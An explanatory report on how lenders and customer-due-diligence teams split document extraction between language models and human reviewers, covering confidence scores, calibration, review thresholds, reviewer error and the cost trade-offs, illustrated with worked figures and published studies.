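# Human review of machine-extracted data in lending and customer checks: confidence thresholds, reviewer error and sampling

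## How does a document pipeline divide work between machine and reviewer?

Before a bank lends money or opens an account, it has to establish who the applicant is, what they earn and how much they hold elsewhere. Most of this information arrives in paper or uploaded documents, such as payslips, bank statements, passports and company records, and has to be entered into a database. Clerks once typed all of it. Banks and lenders now use software for much of this work, including large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and have people check part of the output. Mortgage lenders work this way, as do the teams that carry out customer due diligence (CDD), the checks a bank must make on who a customer is and what risk of financial crime they pose.

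A field is one item of data from a document, such as gross monthly income or date of birth. The extractor is the model or system that reads the document and returns a value for each field. The extractor or a separate program then gives each value a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the value is to be correct. The bank sets a threshold for this score. If a value scores at or above the threshold, the system auto-accepts it, meaning it enters the bank's records without a person looking at it. If the value scores below the threshold, it goes to a reviewer. Coverage is the share of fields that the system auto-accepts at a given threshold.

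### One loan file, from scan to sample

A mortgage applicant might upload a payslip, a bank statement and a passport. The *Selling Guide* from Fannie Mae, which buys a large share of US home loans from lenders, requires the latest payslip to be dated no earlier than 30 days before the loan application and to show all earnings for the year to date. A bank statement must show the institution, the borrower's name as account holder, at least the last four digits of the account number, the period covered, every deposit and withdrawal, and the closing balance. Nearly all of these become fields. The passport adds a name, date of birth, number and expiry date, so twenty fields is a low estimate for one file.

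Optical character recognition (OCR) software first turns the image of the page into text. UiPath's *Training high performing models*, a manual page from an automation software vendor, lists the next steps: software groups characters into words and lines, a model predicts which words belong to which field, a clean-up step rewrites dates and amounts in a standard format, and an algorithm picks one value where a field appears on several pages. Any step can introduce errors. OCR may read a smudged 3 as an 8, and the model may return the year-to-date total as the monthly wage even when every digit is correct.

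Language models can take over the middle of this chain. Some work from the page image, others from the OCR text alone. In the main experiments of *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 received only the text, so it could not check a doubtful digit against the page image. *MADP* (2026) describes an invoice pipeline in which the model's instructions contain the document type, the fields to find, the output format, the allowed values, a few worked examples, and guidance for missing or ambiguous information. The model returns a structured record with a score for each value.

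The simplest of those scores is verbalized confidence, which the language model states when asked how sure it is. The *MADP* pipeline can also run several models on the same document, raise the score where they agree and flag the field where they differ. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) has a language model read the document twice, once field by field and once scanning the whole document for candidate values, and combines the disagreement between the two readings with signals about image quality, OCR and layout. How well any such score separates right values from wrong ones is an open question, and UiPath warns customers that its confidence levels are "NOT true probability estimates".

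Alongside confidence scores, the pipeline uses rule checks, such as whether gross pay minus deductions equals net pay and whether the name on the payslip matches the name in the passport. A failed check can send a field to a reviewer whatever its score. UiPath tells customers to put their effort into such rules and to use confidence levels only as a last resort.

The system then routes each field, either accepting the extracted value or sending it for review. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* defines the aim as accepting as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted fields at or below a chosen limit. The limit applies to accepted fields because approving a wrong value is worse than reviewing a correct one. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) explains that in financial documents, a wrong value that the system approves is a financial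 or compliance error, while a correct value sent to a person only slightly reduces efficiency. A blank field is less dangerous than a plausible but wrong salary, because anyone who opens the record can see that something is missing.

The reviewer now opens the fields that the system held back. In pre-filled review, the reviewer sees the machine's value and confirms or corrects it. In blind re-keying, the reviewer enters the value from the document without seeing the machine's, and software compares the two. The file may then pass through a maker-checker control, in which one party prepares an entry and another must approve it. For example, the reviewer settles the doubtful income figure and a colleague approves it.

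Quality assurance comes last, days or months later. The lender re-examines a selection of completed files to check whether staff and software handled them properly. If the system auto-accepted a field, this may be the first time anyone compares its value with the document.

### How providers set up the split

In Hyperscience's document-processing software, according to the company's *Transcription Settings*, a customer can set confidence thresholds by hand for each type of field, or set a target accuracy and let the software work out the thresholds. Fields above the threshold are accepted without manual entry. Fields below it go to a data keyer, who starts from an empty box unless the customer has chosen to show the machine's best guess.

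Hyperscience's automatic mode requires at least 5,000 checked text fields for structured documents (fixed forms) and 2,000 for semi-structured ones, where the same items appear in different places. Until the customer has that many, the manual thresholds apply. Afterwards, the software recalculates the thresholds every night. The checked fields come from quality assurance sampling, for which the automatic setting draws 10% of fields at first and 1% once the customer has more than 50,000 records. The thresholds are specific to a layout, so automation drops when a customer deploys an updated form and recovers only as new checks accumulate.

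Customers therefore choose a target accuracy rather than work with the raw score. Hyperscience's *Transcription Accuracy and Automation* explains that a field with machine confidence of 0.8726 is not 87% likely to be correct. The scores are not calibrated. If they were, nine in ten values scored 0.9 would be correct. The nightly job compensates by measuring how often fields at each score were wrong. A customer can also switch off manual transcription. The software then processes every field above a minimum legibility threshold, and Hyperscience warns that transcriptions at very low confidence can be quite inaccurate.

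Amazon Web Services' *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract* explains how to connect Textract, which extracts the data, to Amazon Augmented AI, which runs the human review. Its sample configuration for a payslip triggers a review of Gross Pay when two conditions both hold: the match between label and value scores below 60 out of 100, and the words themselves all score below 85. Read literally, this rule would not send a clearly printed payslip to a reviewer through this check, however doubtful the match, because its words would score above 85. These are sample settings, not recommendations. UiPath's *What is Data Extraction Validation* tells customers to look at both the OCR score and the extraction score before they decide on a value.

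AWS offers two further triggers for human review. One sends a form to a reviewer when an expected label, such as Mailing Address, is missing. The other sends a random percentage of forms regardless of score. One sample configuration sends every low-scoring pay date to review, along with a random 5% of those scoring above 90. The standard review screen shows the machine's values, whereas Hyperscience hides its values by default. When a form is sent because a label is missing, however, the reviewer sees no predicted values.

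AWS closed Amazon Augmented AI to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. Google Cloud deprecated the equivalent human review feature of Document AI, its extraction service, on 16 January 2024. It announced that the feature would be unavailable after 16 January 2025 and pointed customers to partner firms. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview*, last updated in June 2026, still lists the features and benefits, so anyone who consults only that page could miss the announcement.

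Confidence thresholds have outlasted these review tools. Microsoft's Content Understanding, a service that extracts fields with generative AI, became generally available with its November 2025 version. Microsoft's best-practice guidance gives the example of sending an invoice to manual review if the total scores under 0.80, and suggests a stricter threshold for a contract's termination date than for a comments box. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) adds that customers should set thresholds field by field and recalibrate them whenever they switch models. A bank that keeps its old thresholds after upgrading its extractor unintentionally changes which documents go to review.

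### Two ways for an error to survive

A wrong value can reach the bank's records if the system accepts it without human review, or if a reviewer is shown it and doesn't correct it, which is called undercorrection.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) writes both routes into one expression. For a threshold $t$, let $A_t$ be the set of documents that the system auto-accepts and $R_t$ the set that it sends to review. The quantity to keep low is

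$$J(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{X \in A_t\}\,\ell_A(X) + \mathbb{1}\{X \in R_t\}\,(\ell_H(X) + \lambda C_H(X))\big]$$

Here $\ell_A$ is the loss from accepting the machine's output for document $X$ without review, $\ell_H$ is the loss that remains after a person has reviewed it, $C_H$ is the cost of the review, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that cost. Descriptions of review tend to omit $\ell_H$. UiPath, for instance, promises that validation by a person makes the data "100% correct", which amounts to setting $\ell_H$ to zero. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements, so it gives no value for $\ell_H$.

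Counting errors in place of losses makes the point easier to see. The detection rate $d$ is the share of wrong values put before a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. If $E_A$ errors sit among the auto-accepted fields and $E_R$ among the reviewed ones, the number that survives is

$$E_A + (1 - d)\,E_R$$

Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that a lender processes 10,000 files of 20 fields each, or 200,000 fields. The extractor reads 97% of them correctly and gets 6,000 wrong. The system auto-accepts 170,000 fields, a coverage of 85%, and 99% of those are correct, so 1,700 errors pass without review. The other 4,300 errors are among the 30,000 fields that go to reviewers.

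| | Detection rate 70% | Detection rate 95% | Detection rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in auto-accepted fields | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Errors that reviewers leave in place | 1,290 | 215 | 0 |
| Total errors in the records | 2,990 | 1,915 | 1,700 |
| Share of all 200,000 fields | 1.50% | 0.96% | 0.85% |

The scores in this example concentrate 72% of the errors in the 15% of fields that reviewers read. About one in seven of those fields is wrong, compared with one in a hundred of the fields that nobody reads. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 95% removes 1,075 errors, but the 1,700 errors in unread fields (the first row of the table) remain. They make up 57% of the errors left at 70% detection and 89% at 95%. Training, incentives or better screens for reviewers cannot reduce the 1,700, because reviewers never see them. To reduce that number, the lender has to change what the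 system accepts, with a higher threshold, better scores or rules that catch wrong values with high scores, or find the errors afterwards by sampling.

A reviewer can open a file without checking every field in it. On average, three of a file's twenty fields go to review and the other seventeen are accepted automatically. If low scores fell independently across fields, only about 4% of files would have all twenty fields accepted automatically, and a reviewer would open nearly every file. In practice, low scores probably cluster in bad scans, so more files would pass without review. Either way, a record that a staff member opened a file is weak evidence that anyone compared the income figure with the payslip.

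The table leaves out overcorrection, in which reviewers change or reject values that were right. Of the 30,000 reviewed fields, 25,700 were already correct. If reviewers overcorrected just 1% of those, they would add 257 errors, more than the 215 they miss at a detection rate of 95%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes that evaluations separately report how often reviewers accept wrong values and how often they change right ones.

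Some institutions have staff review every field. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes an industrial system for know-your-customer work (the identity and background checks within CDD) in which staff review every extracted field before anyone makes a decision, and it calls this review a regulatory requirement. With the same 6,000 errors, full review would leave 1,800 at a detection rate of 70% and 300 at 95%. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors and read everything would therefore do slightly better than reviewers who catch 95% but read only 15% of the fields. However, they would have to check 200,000 fields instead of 30,000, and the comparison assumes that they stay as alert when 3% of values are wrong as when 14% are.

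## Do a language model's confidence scores separate right values from wrong ones?

The example at the end of the previous section assumed that the scores put 72% of the wrong values in the 15% of fields that reviewers read. In published tests, some scores do better than that on the kinds of document used to train them. The simplest scores did worse when a researcher tried them on invoices, and a good score can stop working on a new form.

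### Where the scores come from

A language model can give verbalized confidence along with each value, or in reply to a second prompt after it has produced the value. This works with any model because the score is ordinary text.

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces a few characters long, and calculates a probability for each candidate token before choosing one. The token log-probability score is usually the average of the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities. If a model writes a salary in three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, the average, converted back to a probability, is 0.83. This hides the doubt about the third token, which may be the digit that matters. Some providers also don't release these probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, left this score out of their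 tests on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro because it wasn't available for either model at the time.

A confidence score based on agreement across repeated samples requires only extra runs of the model. The software extracts the same field several times with some randomness switched on, and the score is the share of answers that match. Five runs cost five times as much as one and allow only six different scores.

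A trained classifier needs labelled data, so people first establish the correct values for a set of past documents. The classifier, a separate program from the language model, then learns which measurements go with errors. These can include token probabilities, the OCR software's own confidence, the sharpness of the image around the value, and whether two readings agree. For a new field, the classifier takes the same measurements and returns a probability that the value is correct.

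### Honest numbers and useful numbers

Researchers usually measure calibration, the agreement between scores and outcomes, by the expected calibration error (ECE). They group fields by score, measure the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct values, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|$$

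Here $n_b$ is the number of fields in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well scores rank correct values above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Take 100 fields, 90 of them correct, and three ways of scoring them:

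| How the scores fall | ECE | AUROC | Accepted at a threshold of 0.90 | Errors among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every field scores 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 100 | 10 |
| 80 fields score 0.95 (76 correct), 20 score 0.70 (14 correct) | 0 | 0.72 | 80 | 4 |
| Correct values score 0.60, wrong ones 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to review. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to explain why they report both measures. The scores of 0.60 and 0.50 are badly calibrated but perfectly ordered, so a lender could move its threshold to 0.55 and catch every error. Recalibration does much the same thing by mapping each score to the success rate observed at that score. Because it keeps the order, it can't fix a score that ranks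 badly. The scores of 0.95 and 0.70 are the realistic case, where both are well calibrated but four of the ten errors still go unreviewed.

For comparison, the lender in the previous section had an implied AUROC of 0.79, if its scores had only two levels, high and low.

### Four kinds of score on the same invoices

*Beyond Logprobs* tests all four kinds of score on DocILE, a public collection of real business invoices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracted the values, and about 26% of them were wrong. The classifier, ExtractConf, was trained on 1,072 labelled fields and tested on another 267.

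| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier with token probabilities only | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier with OCR measurements only | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Classifier with all 40 measurements | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Same classifier after recalibration | 0.926 | 0.034 |

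At a threshold of 0.5, verbalized confidence and average log-probability would each have auto-accepted all 267 fields, including the roughly 71 that were wrong. The full classifier is far better at ranking right values above wrong ones, but before recalibration its scores were less well calibrated than those from five-sample agreement.

Training accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain from 0.705 to 0.928. The plain average of the token probabilities scored 0.705, while a classifier trained on those probabilities and the type of field scored 0.880. The classifier could use the lowest probability in a value as well as the average, which probably helps when a single digit is doubtful.

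The paper's two readings of each document, one field by field and one of the whole page, tend to produce different errors. The field-by-field prompt, called Hunter, requires a value for every field, so the model tends to invent plausible values where a field is missing or unclear. The whole-page prompt, Mapper, doesn't require the model to fill in missing fields, but the model tends to overlook inconspicuous ones. If a payslip has no bonus line, Hunter may return a nearby amount as the bonus while Mapper returns nothing, and the classifier treats that mismatch as a sign of possible error. The classifier also compares where on the page each reading found its value, because two readings that took the same number from different places may agree only by coincidence. Adding the Mapper measurements raised AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928.

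The test set is too small for small differences in this table to mean much. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 0.70 from 71 wrong and 196 correct values has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, and more if errors cluster within invoices, so verbalized confidence, log-probability and five-sample agreement are too close to rank. The gap between them and the full classifier is much too large to be due to chance. The paper also claims near-perfect accuracy when the system accepts 80% of fields, which is impossible on these data. If 73% of all fields are correct, the accepted 80% can be at most 92% correct. The author works for Perfios, a software vendor, and nobody has yet published a repeat with a newer model.

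### How a misread character gets a high score

Suppose a payslip shows gross pay of 3,450 and the OCR software reads the smudged 3 as an 8. The language model receives text with "Gross pay" next to 8,450. It copies the number and gives every token a probability close to 1, because nothing in the text points to a 3. If asked to state its confidence, the model has only the same clear label and number to judge from. Five repeated runs return 8,450 five times. None of these three scores reveals the error, because they measure uncertainty in the copying and the OCR software made the error before that step.

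*Beyond Logprobs* makes this argument, and its classifier relied most on how closely the OCR text in that part of the page matched the extracted value. The paper also claims that extraction errors come from the document and not from the model. The evidence for this is weak, since OCR measurements alone reached 0.896 against 0.880 for token probabilities, a gap well within the margin of error. The claim also doesn't account for confusion between year-to-date and monthly pay, which may occur even when OCR confidence is excellent.

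*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) compared look-alike fields, which share a type with another field on the form, such as one of two dates or three names, with fields that are the only one of their type. Scores separated right values from wrong ones less well for the look-alikes in all six test settings, with AUROC lower by 0.050 to 0.133. Payslips have many look-alikes, such as gross and net pay, amounts for this period and the year to date, and the pay date and the end of the pay period.

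### Why stated confidence runs high

Language models can also be overconfident when answering questions that don't involve reading a document. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study (one that fixes its analysis before collecting data) of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

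The models were most overconfident on hard questions. In one test, LifeEval, they were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and guessed the age at which the person would die. They also estimated the probability that the guess was within a set number of years of the truth. The actual probability came from official US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the actual probability was 10%. With a 20-year allowance, confidence was 81% and the probability was 92%, so the models were too cautious. If extraction follows the same pattern, scores will be most inflated on bad scans and unfamiliar forms, where a lender most needs a warning.

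Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, trace part of the problem to the way software asks the question. A model that has little information about a subject tends to give high confidence to any claim in its prompt. It might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. Their remedy is to generate rival answers, ask for the model's confidence in each one separately, and divide by the total:

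$$\text{adjusted confidence} = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i\right)}$$

Here $c_0$ is the confidence in the original answer, $c_i$ is the confidence in each rival answer, and $w_i$ is a weight that shrinks when a rival repeats another answer or doesn't contradict the original. If a model gave 0.9 to monthly pay of 3,450 and 0.8 to the year-to-date figure of 41,400, the adjusted score would be 0.9 ÷ 1.7, or 0.53, and the field would probably go to a reviewer. The method reduced calibration error on trivia questions and biographies, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test it on documents. It should help most when a page contains two plausible values. It would do little for the smudged 3, because nothing in the OCR text would lead the model to assign any confidence to 3,450.

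Many scores also cluster at the top of the scale. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, so many answers shared the maximum score that even the strictest threshold let through 24% of the wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a worse case in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57% right, and its AUROC of 0.554 was barely above chance. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations on the same questions reached an AUROC of about 0.8, so the activations held a good deal of information about correctness that was not reflected in the model's stated confidence.

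Retraining can bring some of that information into the stated number, but it is easy to do badly. Cacioli had the model answer each training question ten times, then trained it to state its share of correct answers as its confidence. Under the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions where the most common answer was right. That left almost no examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. After seeing this fail, Cacioli added a second attempt that kept all the questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774. But the retrained model nearly always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

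Wang and colleagues found the same concentration of high scores in small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers received high scores along with right ones. Training that rewards calibrated scores lowered the calibration error but left AUROC flat, a result similar to that of the constant score in the table of 100 fields. Such training can adjust only the scores that a model already produces, and these models rarely produced low ones.

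A proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence score halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question the model solves 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training set then includes equal numbers of examples at each target. Used before five different reward-based training methods, CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination on 16 benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. A bank that rents a closed model through a provider can't retrain it this way, but can still use rival answers, which need only extra prompts.

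### Where the models' own scores do well

Verbalized confidence has also produced good results, mostly with larger or newer models. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 0.037 for five commercial and open reasoning models and 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. This appears to conflict with the pile-up in small reasoning models, but model size and the task may each explain part of the difference. The difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its prompt, since a guess within one year is less likely to succeed than a guess within twenty. A model reading OCR text has no similar sign that a digit was cleanly misread.

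*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best figures for stated confidence. On 99 trivia questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement across three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790, because all three samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and trivia questions are very different from bank statements. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same fixed answers in equivalent words, the confidence scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 in one direction or the other. A lender that edits its prompt should therefore expect some fields to move into or out of human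 review, even if every extracted value stays the same.

Goh and Mueller's method for scoring extracted data, CONSTRUCT, sends five different prompts in parallel to a checking model, which can be cheaper than the extractor. The model scores the whole record in response to some prompts and every field in response to others. For a third type of prompt, it lists suspect fields before giving an overall score, and CONSTRUCT counts each listed field as 0.1 and the rest as 0.9. CONSTRUCT then averages the field scores. It needs no labelled data or token probabilities, and it uses five prompts however many fields the record has.

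Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on financial news, personal data, insurance claims and data tables, using outputs from five models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its scores separated wrong fields from right ones better than a single prompt that scored all fields at once, and better than a separate checking prompt for each field. The result is encouraging for banks without labelled documents, but they work for Cleanlab, which sells tools of this kind, and the tests used text rather than page images. A checking model that reads the same faulty OCR text as the extractor can't detect a misread digit unless another figure on the page contradicts it.

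Faulty reference answers can distort all such tests. Goh and Mueller found major errors in the reference answers of existing public benchmarks, so they built their own set. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that the automatic marking had rejected seven correct answers. If the answer key is wrong, a correct value with a high score looks like overconfidence. Similarly, a lender that trains a classifier on its reviewers' past corrections also trains it on their mistakes.

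### What happens on a new form

Harikrishnan and colleagues at the technology company Quantiphi ran the most thorough test of whether confidence scores stay reliable when the documents change. Google's Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and a second, smaller model received the page and those values and marked where each one appeared. A classifier then computed the confidence scores from the second model's internal activations and token probabilities, along with a check of the OCR text inside the marked area. For each field, it returned one probability that the value was correct and another that the location was. The classifier was trained on about 75,000 labelled fields from invoices and other business documents.

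The test covered documents like those in the training data and two form types that the classifier had never seen: FormNLU, a set of notices about large shareholdings, and VRDU, a set of registration filings by foreign agents. These are the results for values:

| | Familiar documents | FormNLU | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in the test | 15,291 | 6,229 | 501 |
| Correct among all fields | 60% | 77% | 86% |
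| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
| ECE | 0.031 | 0.193 | 0.354 |
| Accepted at a threshold of 0.90 | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Correct among those accepted | 95% | 82% | 98% |

On familiar documents the score did very well, raising accuracy from 60% among all fields to 95% among those it accepted. (The test marks a value as wrong unless it matches the reference after removing spaces and capital letters. Some of these errors may be predictable differences in format, which would make the ranking easier.)

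On FormNLU, the score barely separated right values from wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.90, the system would have auto-accepted about 2,100 fields, nearly 400 of them wrong. Accepted values were 82% correct, compared with 77% if every value had been accepted. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 cut the share of accepted fields from 74% to 34% but left their accuracy at 82%. On VRDU, the scores failed in a less dangerous way. Accepted values were 98% correct, but the scores were so low that 84% of fields would have gone to a reviewer, even though most values in the set were right.

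Changing the extractor made little difference. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which was less accurate on these documents, AUROC for values was 0.956 on familiar documents, 0.692 on FormNLU and 0.753 on VRDU. Asking the smaller model whether each value was right, without asking for a location, didn't help either. A classifier trained on its activations during this task scored 0.929 on familiar documents and 0.501 on FormNLU.

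A classifier learns associations that hold in its training documents. A pattern of activations may go with errors on invoices because of where totals sit or how dates look, but mean nothing on a shareholding notice. Harikrishnan and colleagues have direct evidence of this for the location scores. They fitted a simple linear model to one group of activations twice, first with labels from the familiar documents and then with labels from FormNLU. On FormNLU, the first model had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance, and the second had 0.911. The activations still held the information, but the classifier was weighting them wrongly. They add that they haven't shown that this shift causes the whole loss.

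ExtractConf transferred better from invoices to receipts, with an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 fields and no retraining. This may be because it relies on OCR quality and image sharpness, which mean much the same on any page. Receipts also resemble invoices far more than shareholding notices do. Harikrishnan and colleagues tested their classifier without internal activations, using only token probabilities and OCR checks. Its value scores were about as poor on the new forms as the full version's, at 0.614 on FormNLU and 0.769 on VRDU.

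### Repairing scores with labelled fields

Recalibration is an easy fix that cut ExtractConf's calibration error on receipts from 0.237 to 0.025, using labelled fields from other receipts in the same set. Harikrishnan and colleagues tried a simpler version, a single adjustment fitted to 100 labelled fields from the new form. Calibration error fell in all eight cases but remained between 0.069 and 0.354, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 on familiar documents. This kind of adjustment changes the scores but not their ranking, so it couldn't have made the FormNLU scores better at separating right values from wrong ones.

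Further training of the classifier on fields from the new form can change the ranking. With about 120 labelled fields, the AUROC for locations rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on FormNLU and from 0.675 to 0.829 on VRDU. These figures, which are prominent in the paper's summary, concern whether the system marked the right place on the page. A lender cares more about whether the extracted value, such as an income figure, is correct. The AUROC for values rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on FormNLU but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on VRDU, where it was still only 0.769 with 358 labelled fields.

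The VRDU decline may be partly noise. Harikrishnan and colleagues had at most 143 fields left for testing after setting some aside for training. Perhaps 20 of those were wrong, so either figure could be off by nearly 0.1. The 124 training fields would have included only about 17 errors. The more accurate an extractor is, the more fields people have to label to collect enough errors to train a classifier.

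On FormNLU, the value score kept improving with more labels, reaching 0.908 with 584 fields from 50 documents and 0.935 with 1,166 fields from 100 documents. A lender could label that many payslips from a large payroll provider, since they arrive every day, but not from a small employer whose staff apply for three mortgages a year.

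## Where should the threshold for human review be set?

Even when confidence scores rank fields well, a lender has to decide how high a score must be for a value to skip human review. The best threshold depends on what a review costs, what an error costs and how many errors reviewers catch, so a lender can't rely on a vendor's example, such as Microsoft's 0.80 for an invoice total.

### What a review costs and what it prevents

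Let $p$ be the probability that a field is correct, $R$ the cost of reviewing it, $L$ the loss from an error and $d$ the detection rate. If the system accepts the field, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If a person reviews it, the lender pays $R$ and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost $(1-p)(1-d)L$ on average. Ignoring overcorrection, accepting is at least as cheap when

$$(1-p)L \le R + (1-p)(1-d)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{R}{dL}$$

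With a perfect reviewer ($d = 1$), this is the reject option that Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a classifier that can decline to answer at a cost $c$, where a wrong answer costs 1. The classifier should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $1 - c$. Here $c$ is $R/L$. Chow's rule assumes that a declined case adds no loss beyond $c$, so $d$ has to be added to account for reviewers who miss errors.

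If a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $25, the threshold is 0.98 for a perfect reviewer and about 0.971 for one who catches 70% of errors. Leaving a field unread when it is 97.5% likely to be correct costs 62.5 cents on average. A perfect reviewer prevents all of that loss for 50 cents, so the review is worth doing. The 70% reviewer prevents only about 44 cents of it for the same price, so the lender should accept the field unread.

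Weaker reviewers therefore justify less review, even though they also leave more errors behind. For example, the lender from the first section has 200,000 fields, 6,000 of them wrong. Each row below shows a different threshold, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Coverage | Wrong among accepted fields | Errors left, perfect reviewers | Total cost, perfect reviewers | Errors left, 70% detection | Total cost, 70% detection |
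|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | $100,000 | 1,800 | $145,000 |
| 60% | 0.4% | 450 | $51,250 | 2,115 | $92,875 |
| 85% | 1.0% | 1,700 | $57,500 | 2,990 | $89,750 |
| 95% | 2.0% | 3,800 | $100,000 | 4,460 | $116,500 |
| 100% | 3.0% | 6,000 | $150,000 | 6,000 | $150,000 |

Coverage of 60% costs the least if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the cheapest coverage is 85%. Staff then read 30,000 fields instead of 80,000, but the records contain more than six times as many errors. Reviewing fewer fields is the cheapest response to missed errors only if reviewers can't get better at catching them. At 85% coverage, raising detection from 70% to 95% would remove 1,075 errors, worth about $26,900, so the lender could spend nearly 90 cents more on each review and still save money.

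Overcorrection lowers the threshold further. If reviewers who catch 70% of errors also change 1% of correct values to wrong ones, and each of these new errors costs $25, the threshold falls from 0.971 to about 0.958. Cheaper reviews raise the threshold. Once a reviewer has opened a file to check one doubtful field, checking a second may cost only 10 cents, which puts the threshold for the second field at 0.994. It can therefore make sense to check more fields in a file that is already open, including some the system would otherwise accept without review.

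The rule needs a true probability, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has exact probabilities in practice and that the costs are usually unknown too. Inexact probabilities matter only around the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Checking accuracy around the threshold still takes many labelled fields. If 98% of 1,000 labelled fields are correct, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way, as large as the gap between the two thresholds of 0.98 and 0.971.

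### Accuracy means little without coverage

The first two columns of the table give points on a risk–coverage curve. Software draws the curve by sorting labelled fields from the highest score to the lowest, accepting progressively more of them, and plotting the error rate among accepted fields against the share accepted. The curve stays near zero for most of its length if the score is good, and is roughly flat at the overall error rate if the score is worthless. At full coverage, the error rate is the same for every score used with the same extractor, because the system accepts every field.

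The area under this curve is a common summary, and lower is better. On the invoices in *Beyond Logprobs*, an uninformative score would have an area of about 0.27. The average token log-probability had an area of 0.145, agreement across five samples had 0.138, and a classifier trained on token probabilities had 0.076. The advantage of five-sample agreement over the average log-probability looked clearer on AUROC.

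Any extractor with a reasonably good confidence score can report high accuracy by accepting very few fields. The lender in the table could advertise 99.6% accuracy at 60% coverage without mentioning the 80,000 fields its staff had to read. Harikrishnan and colleagues reported an extreme case in which a confidence score for the location of values reached an AUROC of 0.980 but accepted only 1% of fields, because fewer than 2% of the locations were right.

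The limit that ruled out the accuracy claimed in *Beyond Logprobs* applies to any system. If a share $e$ of all fields is wrong and the system accepts a share $c$ without review, the error rate among accepted fields is at least $(e - (1 - c))/c$. If 3% of fields are wrong and the system accepts 99%, about 2% of accepted fields would be wrong even if every field sent to review were an error.

### Income and a middle name

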